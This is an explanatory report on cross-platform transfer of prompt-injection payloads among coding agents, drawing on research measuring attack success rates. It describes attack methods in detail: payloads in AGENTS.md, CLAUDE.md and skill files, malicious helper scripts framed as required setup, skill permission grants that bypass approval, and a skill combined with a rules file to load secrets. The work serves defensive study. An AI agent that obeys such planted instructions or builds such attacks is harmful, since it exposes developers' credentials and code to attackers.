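# Cross-platform transfer of prompt-injection payloads among coding agents

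## What is a coding agent, and when does an injected instruction transfer to another one?

A coding agent is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, edit code and run commands in a loop. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each pair a company's own software with its own models, while OpenCode is an open-source program that runs with models from several companies. All four take guidance from text files in the project they are working on, and competing agents read largely the same kinds of file, so a malicious instruction written for one agent can also work on another. This is called cross-platform transfer. It matters mostly because public code repositories and registries (public catalogues of add-ons) serve the users of every agent, so an attacker who plants an instruction there cannot choose which agent opens it.

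The harness is the software around the model. In Anthropic's glossary of Claude Code terms, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it; the harness provides file access, command execution, permission checks and the loop that chains actions together. An attack always acts on a harness and a model together, under some set of permissions, so researchers measure its success on that combination, or agent configuration. Nobody can say whether "Codex" is vulnerable to a given file without knowing the model and the settings.

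### One turn of a coding agent

Bolin (2026), a member of OpenAI's technical staff, describes the sequence for Codex in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. When a user makes a request, such as adding a diagram to the project's README file, the harness builds a list of messages to place before it. Each message has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give its content. System ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. Codex inserts a developer message about the sandbox (limits, enforced outside the model, on what the agent's commands can reach) and about when to ask for permission. It then adds a message in the user role with instructions gathered from several places, including the project's instruction file, AGENTS.md, followed by a short description of the working directory and then the request. OpenAI's server combines these with a system message, the tool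 definitions and Codex's base instructions into one continuous text for the model.

The model can respond with a closing message to the user, which ends the turn, or with a request for a tool call, such as reading a file or running a command. The model doesn't execute anything itself, so the harness checks the requested action against its rules, then runs it, blocks it or asks the user. The harness appends the result to the text and queries the model again. A single turn may take hundreds of these rounds. Each new prompt contains all of the previous one, so a sentence that the agent read from a file in the third round is still in the prompt in the thirtieth, unless the harness has compressed the conversation to save space.

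Claude Code runs the same kind of loop. According to Anthropic, its instruction file, CLAUDE.md, arrives at the start of every session in a user message after the system prompt. If a project has only an AGENTS.md, recent versions can read that instead. Skills are reusable folders built around a SKILL.md file with instructions and often scripts. The model receives a short description of each skill at the start and the full text only when a task calls for it, so a malicious line in the body of a skill may sit on the disk for weeks without reaching the model. The approval mode decides which actions run automatically. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Manual mode asks the user before every file edit and shell command, whereas in Auto mode a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks those it rates as risky, so the same command proposed by the same model can have different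 results in the two modes.

### Indirect prompt injection

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) pointed out that an application that fetches web pages, emails or code also exposes the model to text written by strangers. They named this attack indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material that the system reads while doing a task for someone else. Their working demonstrations included attacks on Bing's chatbot and on code-completion engines, where they noted that the planted text could sit in code that a project imports.

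In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the model doesn't simply treat such text as data. A database separates commands from values, and a programmer who uses parameterised queries can guarantee that the engine never executes a value as a command. A language model has no such boundary and predicts the next token (a piece of text) from all the text so far. It processes a hidden line in a job applicant's CV the same way as the recruiter's instruction to score the CV. He concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection, and should limit what a misled system can do.

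Role labels are the nearest thing to a marker, but there is direct evidence that they have little effect on which role a model assigns to text. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activations to recognise which role tag surrounded a passage. They used identical web text inside every tag, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. The classifiers identified the model's reasoning passages as reasoning with an average probability of 85% under the correct tags, 83% with all tags removed, and 85% with the whole conversation tagged as the user's. The passages' style therefore affected the result more than their tags did. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate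 rose from 2% where the classifiers measured the least role confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

Still, all but one of the models tested in the same paper resisted ordinary injections almost completely. Ye and colleagues suspect, though, that current defences work by recognising familiar attacks, not by tracking where the text came from. If they are right, a model's refusal of one payload is weak evidence that it will refuse a reworded version.

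Instruction files and skills give an attacker an easier start than web pages do. A web page enters the prompt as tool output, whereas Codex and Claude Code put the project's instruction file in a user message, because the file is meant to instruct the agent. Similarly, *SKILLHARM* (Ning, Zhang et al., 2026), a benchmark of poisoned skills, notes that a user who installs a skill expects the agent to follow its instructions and run its scripts. The model can therefore obey a malicious line in either one without mistaking data for instructions, and would have to object to the line's content in order to refuse.

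### The payload and the file that carries it

The payload is the part of the planted material that is meant to cause the harmful action, and the carrier is whatever brings it to the agent. Two recent schemes separate the two. Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, classify the delivery route separately from the form of the attack and from the way it spreads. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) places delivery outside the injected text and treats each component as something an experimenter can replace without changing the others.

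An experiment in *GitInject* (2026) shows why the separation is useful. The target was an automated workflow in which Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, handles pull requests (proposed changes to a repository). The attacks aimed either to manipulate the approval of a change or to steal an access token. The experimenters generated ten paraphrases for each combination of aim and carrier, where the carrier was either CLAUDE.md or the body of the pull request. Every paraphrase succeeded when placed in CLAUDE.md and failed when placed in the pull request body. The experiment covered only one workflow and one model, with a single run per paraphrase, but within those limits the outcome depended on the carrier and not on the phrasing.

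The carrier can also determine whether the model reads the payload. Ning and colleagues pursue the same harmful aim through prose in a skill's documentation, a pointer to an added document, PDF or script, or code inside a script the skill already had. In the last case, an agent may run the payload without the model reading it.

### Verbatim transfer, adapted transfer and new attacks

Verbatim transfer occurs when a payload succeeds, unchanged, on an agent configuration it was not written for. *CARI* (2026) took payloads from mini-swe-agent, a small research harness, and ran them unaltered on two commercial products while keeping the model the same. With GPT-5.4-mini, the average success rate fell from 84.7% on mini-swe-agent to 61.3% on Codex. Two of the attacks still worked every time on Codex, while two others stopped working entirely.

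Adapted transfer occurs when the payload succeeds on the other agent after changes to file names, paths, settings or wording. *CARI* next tested this kind of transfer. The attacks whose success had fallen most contained explicit security-sensitive commands or paths, so the experimenters replaced that wording with more general diagnostic language and kept the objective, context and test for success the same.

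A modified payload can reasonably be counted as an adaptation of the original, rather than a new attack, if it keeps the same steps and harmful action. If somebody writes a new payload around a general trick, such as posing as routine project setup, the two attacks share an idea but nothing has transferred. Counting shared ideas as transfer would make nearly every prompt injection an example of it. The border is not sharp, since two attacks can have the same arrangement of components without sharing any words, as *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* observes. The distinction still matters in practice because a scanner that searches for known text can catch a verbatim copy on any platform, may miss an adapted one, and can't be expected to catch a new attack.

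The success of a payload built for several platforms from the start can also resemble transfer. In one type of attack from Ning and colleagues, a script rewrites the installed skill in the separate skill folders of several harnesses, so the altered version is present whichever one the victim uses. Because the attacker planned for several agents, success on all of them is weaker evidence that an attack on one agent would work on the others.

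### What differs between two agents

Three things can change when a payload moves to another agent: the file format, the model and the harness. The format is the file's name, location and structure, which determine whether the second agent recognises the file as guidance. The model and the harness are easier to confuse because a user who switches from Claude Code to Codex normally changes both at once.

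Experiments can separate the effect of the model from that of the framework. *SkillJect* (2026) took malicious skills generated against one model and tried them on others without further refinement. The skills remained partly effective, though less so on GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Differences between those runs suggest differences between the models, such as how readily each runs an unfamiliar helper script. *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files* (2026) tested transfer between frameworks instead. It tuned a malicious prompt for instruction files on an agent built with the OpenHands framework, then applied it directly to agents built with others. The prompt remained effective on average, but vulnerability varied substantially between frameworks even when the model was the same. The paper attributes this to differences in the frameworks'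 system prompts and in how they arrange the parts of the input.

That explanation also shows why the separation is never perfect. The harness writes much of the text that the model reads, so a new harness can change how the model reacts to an identical payload. Switching models in Codex also changes part of the prompt, even if the user changes nothing else, because, as Bolin notes, Codex ships with base instructions specific to each model.

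### Three probabilities

A planted payload has to get through three stages, and its chance of success is the product of the chances at each:

P(success) = P(payload is read) × P(agent acts on it, given reading) × P(the action achieves the harm, given acting)

"Read" here includes running a poisoned script. The first factor depends on the format and on the harness's rules for loading files. The second depends mainly on the model, with some influence from the harness's prompt. The third depends on the approval mode, the sandbox and the machine. For example, network limits may block an upload that the model requests, or the model may try to copy a credential that isn't on the machine. Any of the three can lower the success rate on a second agent, so the fall from 84.7% to 61.3% in *CARI* does not, by itself, show that Codex made the model less likely to follow injected instructions.

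The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test runs in which the attacker's intended result occurs, and it estimates the product of all three factors. Conditional ASR is that share among only the runs in which the agent opened or ran the poisoned file, and it estimates the product of the second and third factors. Dividing ASR by conditional ASR gives the first factor, provided the intended result never occurs unless the agent opens or runs the file.

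In a hypothetical example of what the single figure leaves out, two agents each perform the same task 100 times with the same poisoned skill installed.

| Invented data, 100 runs each | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Opened or ran the poisoned file | 30 | 90 |
| Attempted the planted action | 27 | 54 |
| Harm occurred | 27 | 27 |
| ASR | 27% | 27% |
| Conditional ASR | 90% | 30% |

For Agent A the product is 0.30 × 0.90 × 1.00, and for Agent B it is 0.90 × 0.60 × 0.50. Agent A seldom opens the file but has almost no other protection. If an attacker moved the payload to a file that the agent always loads, and the other factors stayed the same, A's ASR would rise to 90%, while B's would rise by only three percentage points. B's ASR would double to 54% if its user switched off the approval rule or sandbox that stops half of the attempted actions.

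Ning and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran Claude Opus 4.7 in two harnesses against skills with a fixed payload. ASR was 27.4% in Claude Code and 35.1% in OpenCode, but conditional ASR, which counts only runs where the agent engaged with the poisoned file, was nearly equal at 41.3% and 40.5%. Dividing ASR by conditional ASR gives engagement rates of about 66% in Claude Code and 87% in OpenCode. This difference in engagement accounts for the whole gap in ASR, so the lower figure for Claude Code doesn't show that the agent resists the payload better there.

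That first factor isn't all luck, however. When a skill's main document points to a separate malicious file, an agent that becomes suspicious and declines to open that file is counted as never having engaged. Conditional ASR also compares somewhat different sets of attacks, since agents open different files. It is a better guide than ASR to what happens after an agent opens the file, but it doesn't show what the agent would have done with the files it left unopened.

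## Why do competing coding agents read the same instruction files and skills?

The first coding agents each had their own instruction file. Cursor, an AI code editor, used .cursorrules, GitHub Copilot used .github/copilot-instructions.md, and Claude Code used CLAUDE.md. A team that used all three had to keep three copies of the same advice about build commands and code style. Vendors have since adopted two shared formats, AGENTS.md for project instructions and Agent Skills for reusable procedures, and some have also made their agents read or convert files written for rival agents. These changes raise the first of the three probabilities, the chance that a second agent reads the attacker's payload.

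### From private files to shared formats

AGENTS.md is the older of the two shared formats. Agentic AI Foundation's project page, *AGENTS.md*, dates the first commit to 19 August 2025. According to the format's website, it grew out of work by the teams behind OpenAI's Codex, Google's Jules, Cursor, Amp and Factory, which are all coding agents or companies that make them, and more than 60,000 open-source projects use it. *AGENTS.md Specification*, an unofficial guide by s-celles, credits OpenAI alone with creating it. The Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation now maintains AGENTS.md and also governs the Model Context Protocol (MCP), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to external tools, so one body oversees formats that began at competing companies.

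The AGENTS.md format needs little maintenance because the file is ordinary Markdown. *Writing an effective AGENTS.md* (Kearns, 2026) notes that the official guidance has no mandatory sections and no fixed schema. Any agent that can read text can therefore read the file, and an attacker can move a payload from one agent to another without converting it. These files also normally contain commands. The AGENTS.md website tells project owners that agents will attempt to run the relevant tests listed in the file, so a line asking the agent to run something before it finishes is ordinary content for both the owner and the agent.

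Agent Skills began at Anthropic, which later released the format as an open standard. Its website lists 37 products as clients, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenCode. In December 2025, Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, found the specification tiny and "quite heavily under-specified". He expected it to join the same foundation, but there is no mention of a foundation on the Agent Skills website.

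Claude Code adopted AGENTS.md late. In April 2026, Anthropic's documentation still stated that Claude Code read CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md. This changed in version 2.1.277, which dsebastien's personal notes, *Claude Code Memory*, date to 18 September 2026. Before then, text in AGENTS.md reached Claude Code automatically only if the project imported the file or linked to it. An experiment from that spring that planted a payload in AGENTS.md and found Claude Code unaffected would therefore not reliably predict how the current version behaves. The limit on how deeply instruction files can import one another has also changed, from five steps in the July 2025 version of Anthropic's *Manage Claude's memory* to four now.

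### How Codex and Claude Code load instruction files

According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex checks each directory from the project root down to the user's working directory. In each one, it looks for AGENTS.override.md, then AGENTS.md, then any fallback names the user has configured, and takes at most one file. It joins these files from the root down and stops adding them when the total reaches 32 KiB by default, so a long file at the root can leave no room for the files nearest the user's work. OpenAI's *Customization* also describes a global file for personal preferences, kept in the user's Codex home directory.

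Claude Code also loads instruction files from the top down. According to Anthropic, it combines every CLAUDE.md and CLAUDE.local.md from the file system root to the working directory, then adds files in subdirectories once Claude reads or edits something there. It removes block-level HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md before passing the text to the model, but the comments are still included if the model opens the file itself.

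By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md or CLAUDE.local.md in the working directory or above it. Developers normally keep CLAUDE.local.md private and out of version control, so two people using the same agent on the same repository can have different instructions in their prompts. Codex reads AGENTS.override.md instead of the AGENTS.md in the same directory, but Claude Code ignores the override file and reads AGENTS.md.

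Under the conflict rule on the AGENTS.md website, the file closest to the edited code takes precedence, and the user's own request overrides every file. Codex and Claude Code both keep the overridden text in the model's context. Codex puts the closer file later in the prompt, and Anthropic warns that Claude may follow either of two contradictory instructions. A payload in the root file therefore still reaches the model even when a subproject has its own clean instruction file. The second probability is the chance that the model then obeys the payload.

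### Reading and converting rivals' files

Codex reads a CLAUDE.md only if the user has added that name to its list of fallback filenames and the directory has no AGENTS.md. Vaughan (2026), in *Advanced AGENTS.md Patterns for Monorepos*, recommends such a list to teams that use Codex alongside Claude Code and Cursor. Claude Code users can similarly have CLAUDE.md import the AGENTS.md next to it, or make CLAUDE.md a link to that file. Teams use these options so that several agents read the same file.

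Claude Code can also copy instructions from other agents' files into its own. Its /init command, which drafts a CLAUDE.md for a project, reads Cursor and Copilot rules and selects relevant parts to include. A separate /import command appends a one-time copy of files such as AGENTS.md and also brings over skills, commands and tool connections. An instruction that either command copies into CLAUDE.md stays there even if someone deletes the original. Because /init rewrites Cursor rules for Claude, the victim's own agent may adapt a payload for the attacker. It may also drop a suspicious line, and the documentation doesn't indicate which is more likely.

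The table gives the rules for six agents. The entries for Claude Code and Codex come from their vendors. Those for the other four come from the websites of the two shared formats, Anthropic's list of files that /init can convert, and documentation by Atlan, a data company, which names Cursor and Copilot among the readers of AGENTS.md. These sources are stronger evidence of what an agent supports than of what takes precedence. The nearest-file rule in the table is the shared format's, and a vendor may implement it as loosely as Codex does. A dash marks a point that these sources leave open.

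| Agent | Instruction files of its own | Shared or rival files | Order of precedence | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | CLAUDE.md, .claude/CLAUDE.md, CLAUDE.local.md, .claude/rules/ | AGENTS.md if there is no CLAUDE.md; converts Cursor and Copilot rules on request | Organisation, user, then project from the top down; all the text stays in the prompt | .claude/skills/ in the project and in the user's home directory |
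| Codex | AGENTS.override.md; global file in ~/.codex/ | AGENTS.md; CLAUDE.md if the user lists it as a fallback | Global file, then project from the root down; later text takes precedence | Supported |
| Gemini CLI | A different file by default | AGENTS.md if the user names it in .gemini/settings.json | Nearest AGENTS.md | Supported |
| Cursor | .cursorrules, .cursor/rules/ | AGENTS.md | Nearest AGENTS.md | Supported |
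| GitHub Copilot | .github/copilot-instructions.md | AGENTS.md | Nearest AGENTS.md | Supported |
| OpenCode | — | — | — | Supported |

### How a skill loads

A SKILL.md file has a header of named fields followed by instructions in Markdown. According to Agent Skills' *Specification*, an agent loads the name and description, about 100 tokens, at the start of a session. It loads the body, which has a recommended limit of 5,000 tokens, when a task calls for it, and then loads scripts and reference documents only if the task requires them.

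A payload in a skill's description enters every session in which the skill is available, but a script may never enter the prompt. The sample layout in Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* labels the helper script "executed, not loaded". The model gets only the command that starts the script and whatever the script prints, unless it opens the file.

Harnesses are designed to keep a skill's body in context once it has loaded. The Agent Skills guide for developers advises exempting skill text when a long conversation is compressed, since an agent that loses its instructions performs worse without any visible error. After compressing, Claude Code restores the first 5,000 tokens of each recently used skill, up to 25,000 tokens in total. A malicious instruction near the top of a skill can therefore stay in context after most of the surrounding conversation has been compressed.

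The specification covers what a skill folder contains, but each vendor decides where the folder goes. The guide recommends that agents look in both a folder named after the product and a common one, .agents/skills/, so that a skill installed through one product is visible to the others. Some agents also search Claude Code's folder, .claude/skills/, because many existing skills are there. A skill in that folder can therefore reach both Claude Code and some of its competitors. Anthropic's list of locations for Claude Code doesn't include .agents/skills/, so Claude Code doesn't find a skill there unless someone links or copies it across.

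Agents also differ in which skill they use when two have the same name. The guide describes it as a universal convention that a project's skill replaces the user's own, but Claude Code prefers the user's version. If an attacker commits a skill called "deploy" to a repository and a developer already has a personal skill with that name, an agent that follows the guide would run the attacker's version, while Claude Code would run the developer's. However, Claude Code lets a project skill replace one of its bundled skills, so the protection covers only names that the user or the organisation has already given to a skill.

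Coding agents tolerate some errors in skills because their developers want skills written for rival products to work. The guide suggests that an agent should warn about an invalid name and load the skill anyway, but skip a skill with no description or an unreadable header. Claude Code is more permissive and loads both, using the first line of the body in place of a missing description and treating an unreadable header as if none of its fields were set. For a project's skills, the guide suggests only that developers "consider" waiting to load them until the user has marked the folder as trusted.

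### Which header fields have any effect

The specification defines six header fields. The name and description are required, and the licence, compatibility, metadata and allowed-tools fields are optional. Only allowed-tools concerns permissions. The specification lists it as experimental, with support that varies between agents.

In Claude Code, the field grants permissions rather than restricting them, despite its name. The listed tools run without the user's approval during the turn that invokes the skill, and all other tools remain available under the usual rules. Anthropic also notes that the field applies whether or not the user has trusted the folder, so a project's skill receives these permissions even in an automated run in a folder nobody has trusted. An attacker who writes a skill can therefore choose which approval prompts its users skip.

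Claude Code recognises other fields that do restrict a skill. The disallowed-tools field removes tools while the skill is active, and disable-model-invocation stops the model from starting the skill on its own initiative. Neither is in the specification. Uploading a skill with such fields to claude.ai fails with an error, but Claude Code silently ignores fields it doesn't recognise, and a rival that ignored Claude Code's additions in the same way would run the skill without its restrictions. In many agents, the model could not apply the restrictions itself, because most agents with a dedicated tool for loading skills remove the header before passing the text to the model, according to the Agent Skills guide.

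The compatibility field doesn't restrict a skill to one product either. Authors can write in it that a skill is meant for Claude Code, but it is free text, and Claude Code accepts the field without acting on it.

Some features outside the header are specific to one harness. A skill's body can contain a command that Claude Code runs and replaces with its output before the model sees anything. Anthropic states that such commands don't run in claude.ai chat or through its API. Support for scripts also varies. In Microsoft's framework for building agents, scripts in a skill folder run only if the developer has supplied a component to run them.

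### Routes from one file to several agents

In *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe how developers get skills at Transurban, a toll-road company, and believe the same is true at most other firms. Developers download skills from public registries, receive them in open-source repositories they clone, or copy them from a colleague's repository to standardise a workflow. Developers tend to trust these skills as they trust source code, although skills seldom go through the dependency scans and code review that internal libraries get. Yang and colleagues note that an attacker needs to know the structure of a SKILL.md file but nothing about the victim's harness or model.

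A cloned repository is the simplest of these routes. Its instruction files and project skills arrive with the code, and each contributor's agent reads the ones it recognises. To reach more agents, an attacker can put the same text in AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and the Copilot file. The repository will then look like those of many honest teams that support several tools.

Some command-line installers put a skill from a public repository into the folders of several agents at once, or of every agent they support. A user who installs a skill this way to try it in one agent also makes it available to others, which they may open months later with different permissions. Removing the skill from the first agent's folder may not remove it from the rest.

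A single listing in a public skill registry can also serve users of many products. ClawHub's *Agent Skills*, a page on one such registry, lists both product-specific folders and the common .agents/skills/ folder as places where agents will find a skill. The skill format's six header fields include no verified publisher or signature, and a copied skill works as well as the original, so anyone could upload a skill to a second registry after the first had removed it. The format also doesn't prevent registries from republishing one another's content, though how often they do so is unclear. Researchers have already found malicious skills in public registries.

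Ordinary software packages may become another channel for distributing skills. tiangolo's *Library Agent Skills* proposes that libraries include their own skills in an .agents/skills/ folder inside the package, where agents could find them after installation. This would be useful because the people who wrote a library know best how to use it. But if agents adopted the proposal, updating a dependency could change an agent's instructions without anybody installing a skill.

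### When a skill for one agent meets a rules file for another

Maloyan and Namiot describe an attack that combines files for two different products. A Claude Code user invokes a code-review skill whose allowed-tools field lists file reading and Bash, the tool for running shell commands. The repository under review contains a .cursorrules file, written for Cursor, with an instruction to load the project's environment file before reviewing. Environment files often hold passwords and access keys. The agent follows the instruction using the shell access the skill has already approved, which loads the secrets into its shell.

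Maloyan and Namiot label the skill malicious, but its only instruction is to do an ordinary run of the project's tests. The harmful line is in the rules file, and the skill grants the permission that lets that line run without a prompt. A reviewer who saw only one of the files could reasonably approve it.

The example doesn't explain how Claude Code comes to read .cursorrules, which isn't among the instruction files that Anthropic lists as loading at the start of a session. Claude might open the file during the review, and the instruction would then arrive as tool output instead of project guidance. Or the user might have copied the instruction into CLAUDE.md earlier by running /init. The difference matters because in the *GitInject* experiment, the same wording could succeed in CLAUDE.md and fail elsewhere. The sequence also doesn't complete a theft, because loading an environment file only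 exposes the secrets to later commands, and a further step has to send them to the attacker.

A skill's author can pre-approve much less than the whole shell, since the specification's own example limits shell access to two named programs. Maloyan and Namiot are therefore only partly right to blame skills for specifying types of tool and not the targets those tools may touch. In Claude Code, a narrower grant would bring back the approval prompt for the environment file but would not forbid the command.

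Very few of the paper's findings about platforms come from Maloyan and Namiot's own tests. They state that they ran no independent replication experiments and took their success rates from earlier studies. One of these, AIShellJack, tried 314 payloads in rules files for AI code editors and reported success rates between 41% and 84%. The flaws they list with CVE numbers (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities) also come from other people's work on real products. They give no model, software version or number of runs for the combined skill and rules-file attack. They say they describe techniques at a conceptual level, and this attack is best read as a plausible but untested design.

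The paper reports that 73% of "tested platforms" fail to enforce at least one trust boundary, but it doesn't name the platforms or describe the test. They can't be just the five platforms it rates for overall vulnerability, because no whole number out of five gives 73%. Those ratings, from low for Claude Code to critical for Cursor, are judgements based on product features and past vulnerabilities, and the paper gives reasons for only three of them. The number of attack techniques is given as 42 in the abstract but 31 in the introduction.

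Some of those reasons are also out of date. The low rating for Claude Code is based partly on mandatory confirmation of tool use, but confirmation isn't mandatory in Auto mode or when a skill has a broad allowed-tools grant. The paper's January 2026 comparison of skill systems gives Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor and Codex four different formats. Agent Skills now lists all four as clients of a single format, so an attacker can try the same malicious skill folder on all of them instead of rebuilding it for each one.

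## Why does text written to mislead one model also mislead others?

A shared file format can expose a second agent's model to a payload, but the attack works only if the model acts on it. Models from competing companies often act on the same payload, even though each company trains its own. Four causes could contribute: developers train models to follow project guidance, a payload can look like a normal step of the task, most agents offer equivalent file and shell tools, and the models share training data and methods. Experiments have come close to directly testing only the second. The evidence on the others comes from experiments with different aims.

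### Four possible causes

Coding models need to follow a project's instructions to be useful, so developers have good reason to train them to comply, and an attacker can expect some compliance from any competing product. In *Trust Me, Import This*, Liu, Hsu and colleagues (2026) measured this compliance in five open models. They added a plain recommendation for a package they chose to a skill, then counted how often the models wrote code to import the package or commands to install it. On one set of prompts, the rate was 87.5% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B but only 7.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. All five models complied at least some of the time, so the tendency is common, though its strength varies a great deal. The experiment can't show which part of the models' training produced it.

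The best evidence on payloads that look like a normal step comes from *SkillJect*, first released in February 2026 and since revised. The experimenters took the skills and malicious scripts from Skill-Inject, an earlier set of hand-written attacks, and changed only the text in SKILL.md that leads the agent to the script, so that it presents the script as required setup. The attack success rate rose on all four models tested, including from 40.0% to 82.2% on GLM-4.7 and from 26.7% to 48.9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the text's ordinary appearance can't explain the whole increase, because the experimenters also put the new text at the top of the document and revised it using feedback from failed attempts. In a separate test on GLM-4.7, dropping the requirement that the instruction come first reduced success from 97.2% to 78.8%.

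Equivalent tools are a plausible cause because a payload that only needs to read a file or run a command doesn't have to name any product's own functions. None of these experiments tested this by varying the tools. Liu and colleagues did find transfer between models that were only generating code, outside a full agent, so shared tools aren't necessary for the same text to mislead two models. Shared tools probably matter more when the harmful code is already in a script. In the benchmark by Ning and colleagues, script payloads succeeded 66% to 88% of the time across six agent configurations, while document payloads succeeded 21% to 89% of the time. Ning and colleagues found that agents often ran a skill's scripts without inspecting them, which gives differences between models less chance to affect the outcome.

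Shared training is the most speculative explanation. Developers draw on overlapping public text and code and use similar methods to teach models to follow instructions, so their models may have acquired similar weaknesses. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests this explanation for a group of nearly identical attacks that worked on nine models, but does not test it. A proper test would compare models whose training differs in known ways, which is difficult with commercial models because developers disclose little about their training.

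### Ordinary language and optimised strings

Early work on transfer used attacks that looked very different from a poisoned skill. In 2023, Zou and colleagues' *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* described a way to build attack strings using a model's gradients, which estimate how small changes to the input would alter the output. An algorithm uses the gradients to choose replacement tokens, keeps those that make the wanted answer more likely, and repeats this many times. Zou and colleagues reported that strings optimised on open models also drew harmful answers from commercial chatbots.

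A string produced this way may mean nothing to a person, so if it also works on a second model, the two models must process text in some similar way. A payload in ordinary language can be understood without that similarity, because any capable model can understand a request to run a setup script. Whether the payload works then depends only on whether the model complies.

Liu and colleagues tested how much their attack depended on readable meaning by writing it at six levels of explicitness. Simple disguises of the package name barely reduced the success rate, and partial hints reduced it moderately. The rate fell to 0% at the two least explicit levels, which removed the name or heavily obscured it. This drop is partly trivial, since a model can't import a package whose name it can't work out. Still, it suggests that the attack works through the meaning of the text and not through a quirk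 of particular tokens.

The more recent attacks on skills also use automated search, but to find persuasive prose. In *SkillJect*, GPT-3.5-Turbo writes the misleading documentation. Liu and colleagues had a model write additions in the style of a company's compliance policy and keep a library of approaches that had worked. They compared this with a narrower search that could only combine fixed types of edit, such as different styles of installation advice. On Llama-3.1-8B, the narrower search reached 9.1%, hardly better than the plain recommendation, while letting the model write freely reached 78.6%.

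Readable text can still depend on one model's conventions. Dziemian and colleagues analysed attacks from a public competition and found that the most successful strategy was to insert fake reasoning that looked like the model's own. When they tried successful attacks on other models, those using fake reasoning worked 27% of the time, slightly less than the roughly 30% for the three strategies that transferred best. They suggest that reasoning formats may differ between models, but the gap is too small to be strong evidence of this.

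The attacks that worked on nine models were more general. This group contained 63 submissions from one person, which differed only slightly in wording and together succeeded in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios. All 63 described the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, so that the model would treat the injected text as coming from a higher authority. Nothing in this framing is specific to one company's model. However, neither the competition nor the skill experiments tested gradient-built strings on the same targets, so they don't establish which kind of attack transfers better.

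### Skills refined on one model and run on others

*SkillJect* measures transfer most directly. The researchers took 100 skills from ClawHub and paired each with a matching task and a malicious helper script. Each script was designed to disclose secrets, gain extra permissions, change files without authorisation or plant a backdoor. GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrote each SKILL.md to introduce the script, and an agent then attempted the task. An evaluator read the record of the agent's actions and reported whether it had run, ignored or refused the script. If the attack failed, GPT-3.5-Turbo revised the document but not the script, and the agent tried again.

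To test transfer, the experimenters refined the skills on GLM-4.7 and then ran them unchanged on three other models. The table compares these results with those for skills refined on each target model. The last column divides the first figure by the second.

| Target model | Refined on GLM-4.7 | Refined on the target | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 79.8% | 94.7% | 84% |
| GPT-5-mini | 49.8% | 83.8% | 59% |
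| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.8% | 47.0% | 76% |

These rates count any run in which the agent executed the helper script, whether or not harm followed.

The paper compares the transferred rates with the 97.2% that the skills achieved on GLM-4.7. By that measure, the rate falls most on Claude Sonnet 4.6, by 61.4 percentage points. But 50.2 of those points would remain even if the attacker had refined the skills on Sonnet, because Sonnet resists this kind of attack better in general. The other 11.2 come from using skills refined on another model. On GPT-5-mini, the total fall is smaller, at 47.4 points, but 34.0 of them come from the change of model, so the attacker gains most by refining the skills again on GPT-5-mini.

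The paper also reports a rate of 52.8% for Sonnet after five rounds of refinement and does not explain why this differs from the 47.0% in its main results. Using the higher figure lowers the share retained to 68%, which is still above GPT-5-mini's.

Transfer to Sonnet also depended on the aim of the attack. Attacks meant to disclose secrets succeeded 17% of the time with the transferred skills and 34% with skills refined on Sonnet. Attacks meant to plant a backdoor succeeded 42% of the time with either set. The paper attributes the transfer to the general structure of the attack, in which a plausible first step leads to the script, and the losses to differences in safety training and caution with tools. Both explanations fit the figures, but the transfer test didn't vary either factor separately.

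It is also uncertain whether refining the skills on GLM-4.7 helped them transfer. Skills that GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote once, with no feedback, succeeded 80.5% of the time on GLM-4.7, and the paper describes the starting rate on MiniMax-M2.1 as relatively high. If first drafts do about as well on MiniMax-M2.1 as the transferred skills, which succeeded 79.8% of the time, then the basic design transferred and the refinement contributed little. The transfer results don't include this comparison.

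### Why the target's baseline matters

Liu and colleagues ran a fuller version of the same test in May 2026. They optimised a malicious skill on each of five open models and tried it on the others. An attack succeeded if the model answered an ordinary coding request with code whose dependencies included the attacker's chosen package. Success rates exceeded 80% for many of the pairs involving the three Qwen2.5-Coder models, and some reached 100%. Rates were lower for Phi-4-mini, whichever model the skill came from.

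Liu and colleagues conclude that the attack does transfer to Phi-4-mini, but that the model's general resistance keeps success rates low. Even a skill optimised on Phi-4-mini itself succeeded only about 35% of the time, so no transferred skill could be expected to do much better.

The opposite mistake is possible with the Qwen models. The table gives two baselines for each target, measured on the paper's default prompts.

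| Target model | Plain recommendation | Skill optimised on the target |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.1% | 78.6% |
| Phi-4-mini | 11.7% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 66.7% | 89.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 61.3% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 87.5% | 100% |

If T is the success rate of a transferred skill, P the rate for a plain recommendation and O the rate for a skill optimised on the target, then the share of the possible gain that survives the move is:

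retained gain = (T − P) / (O − P)

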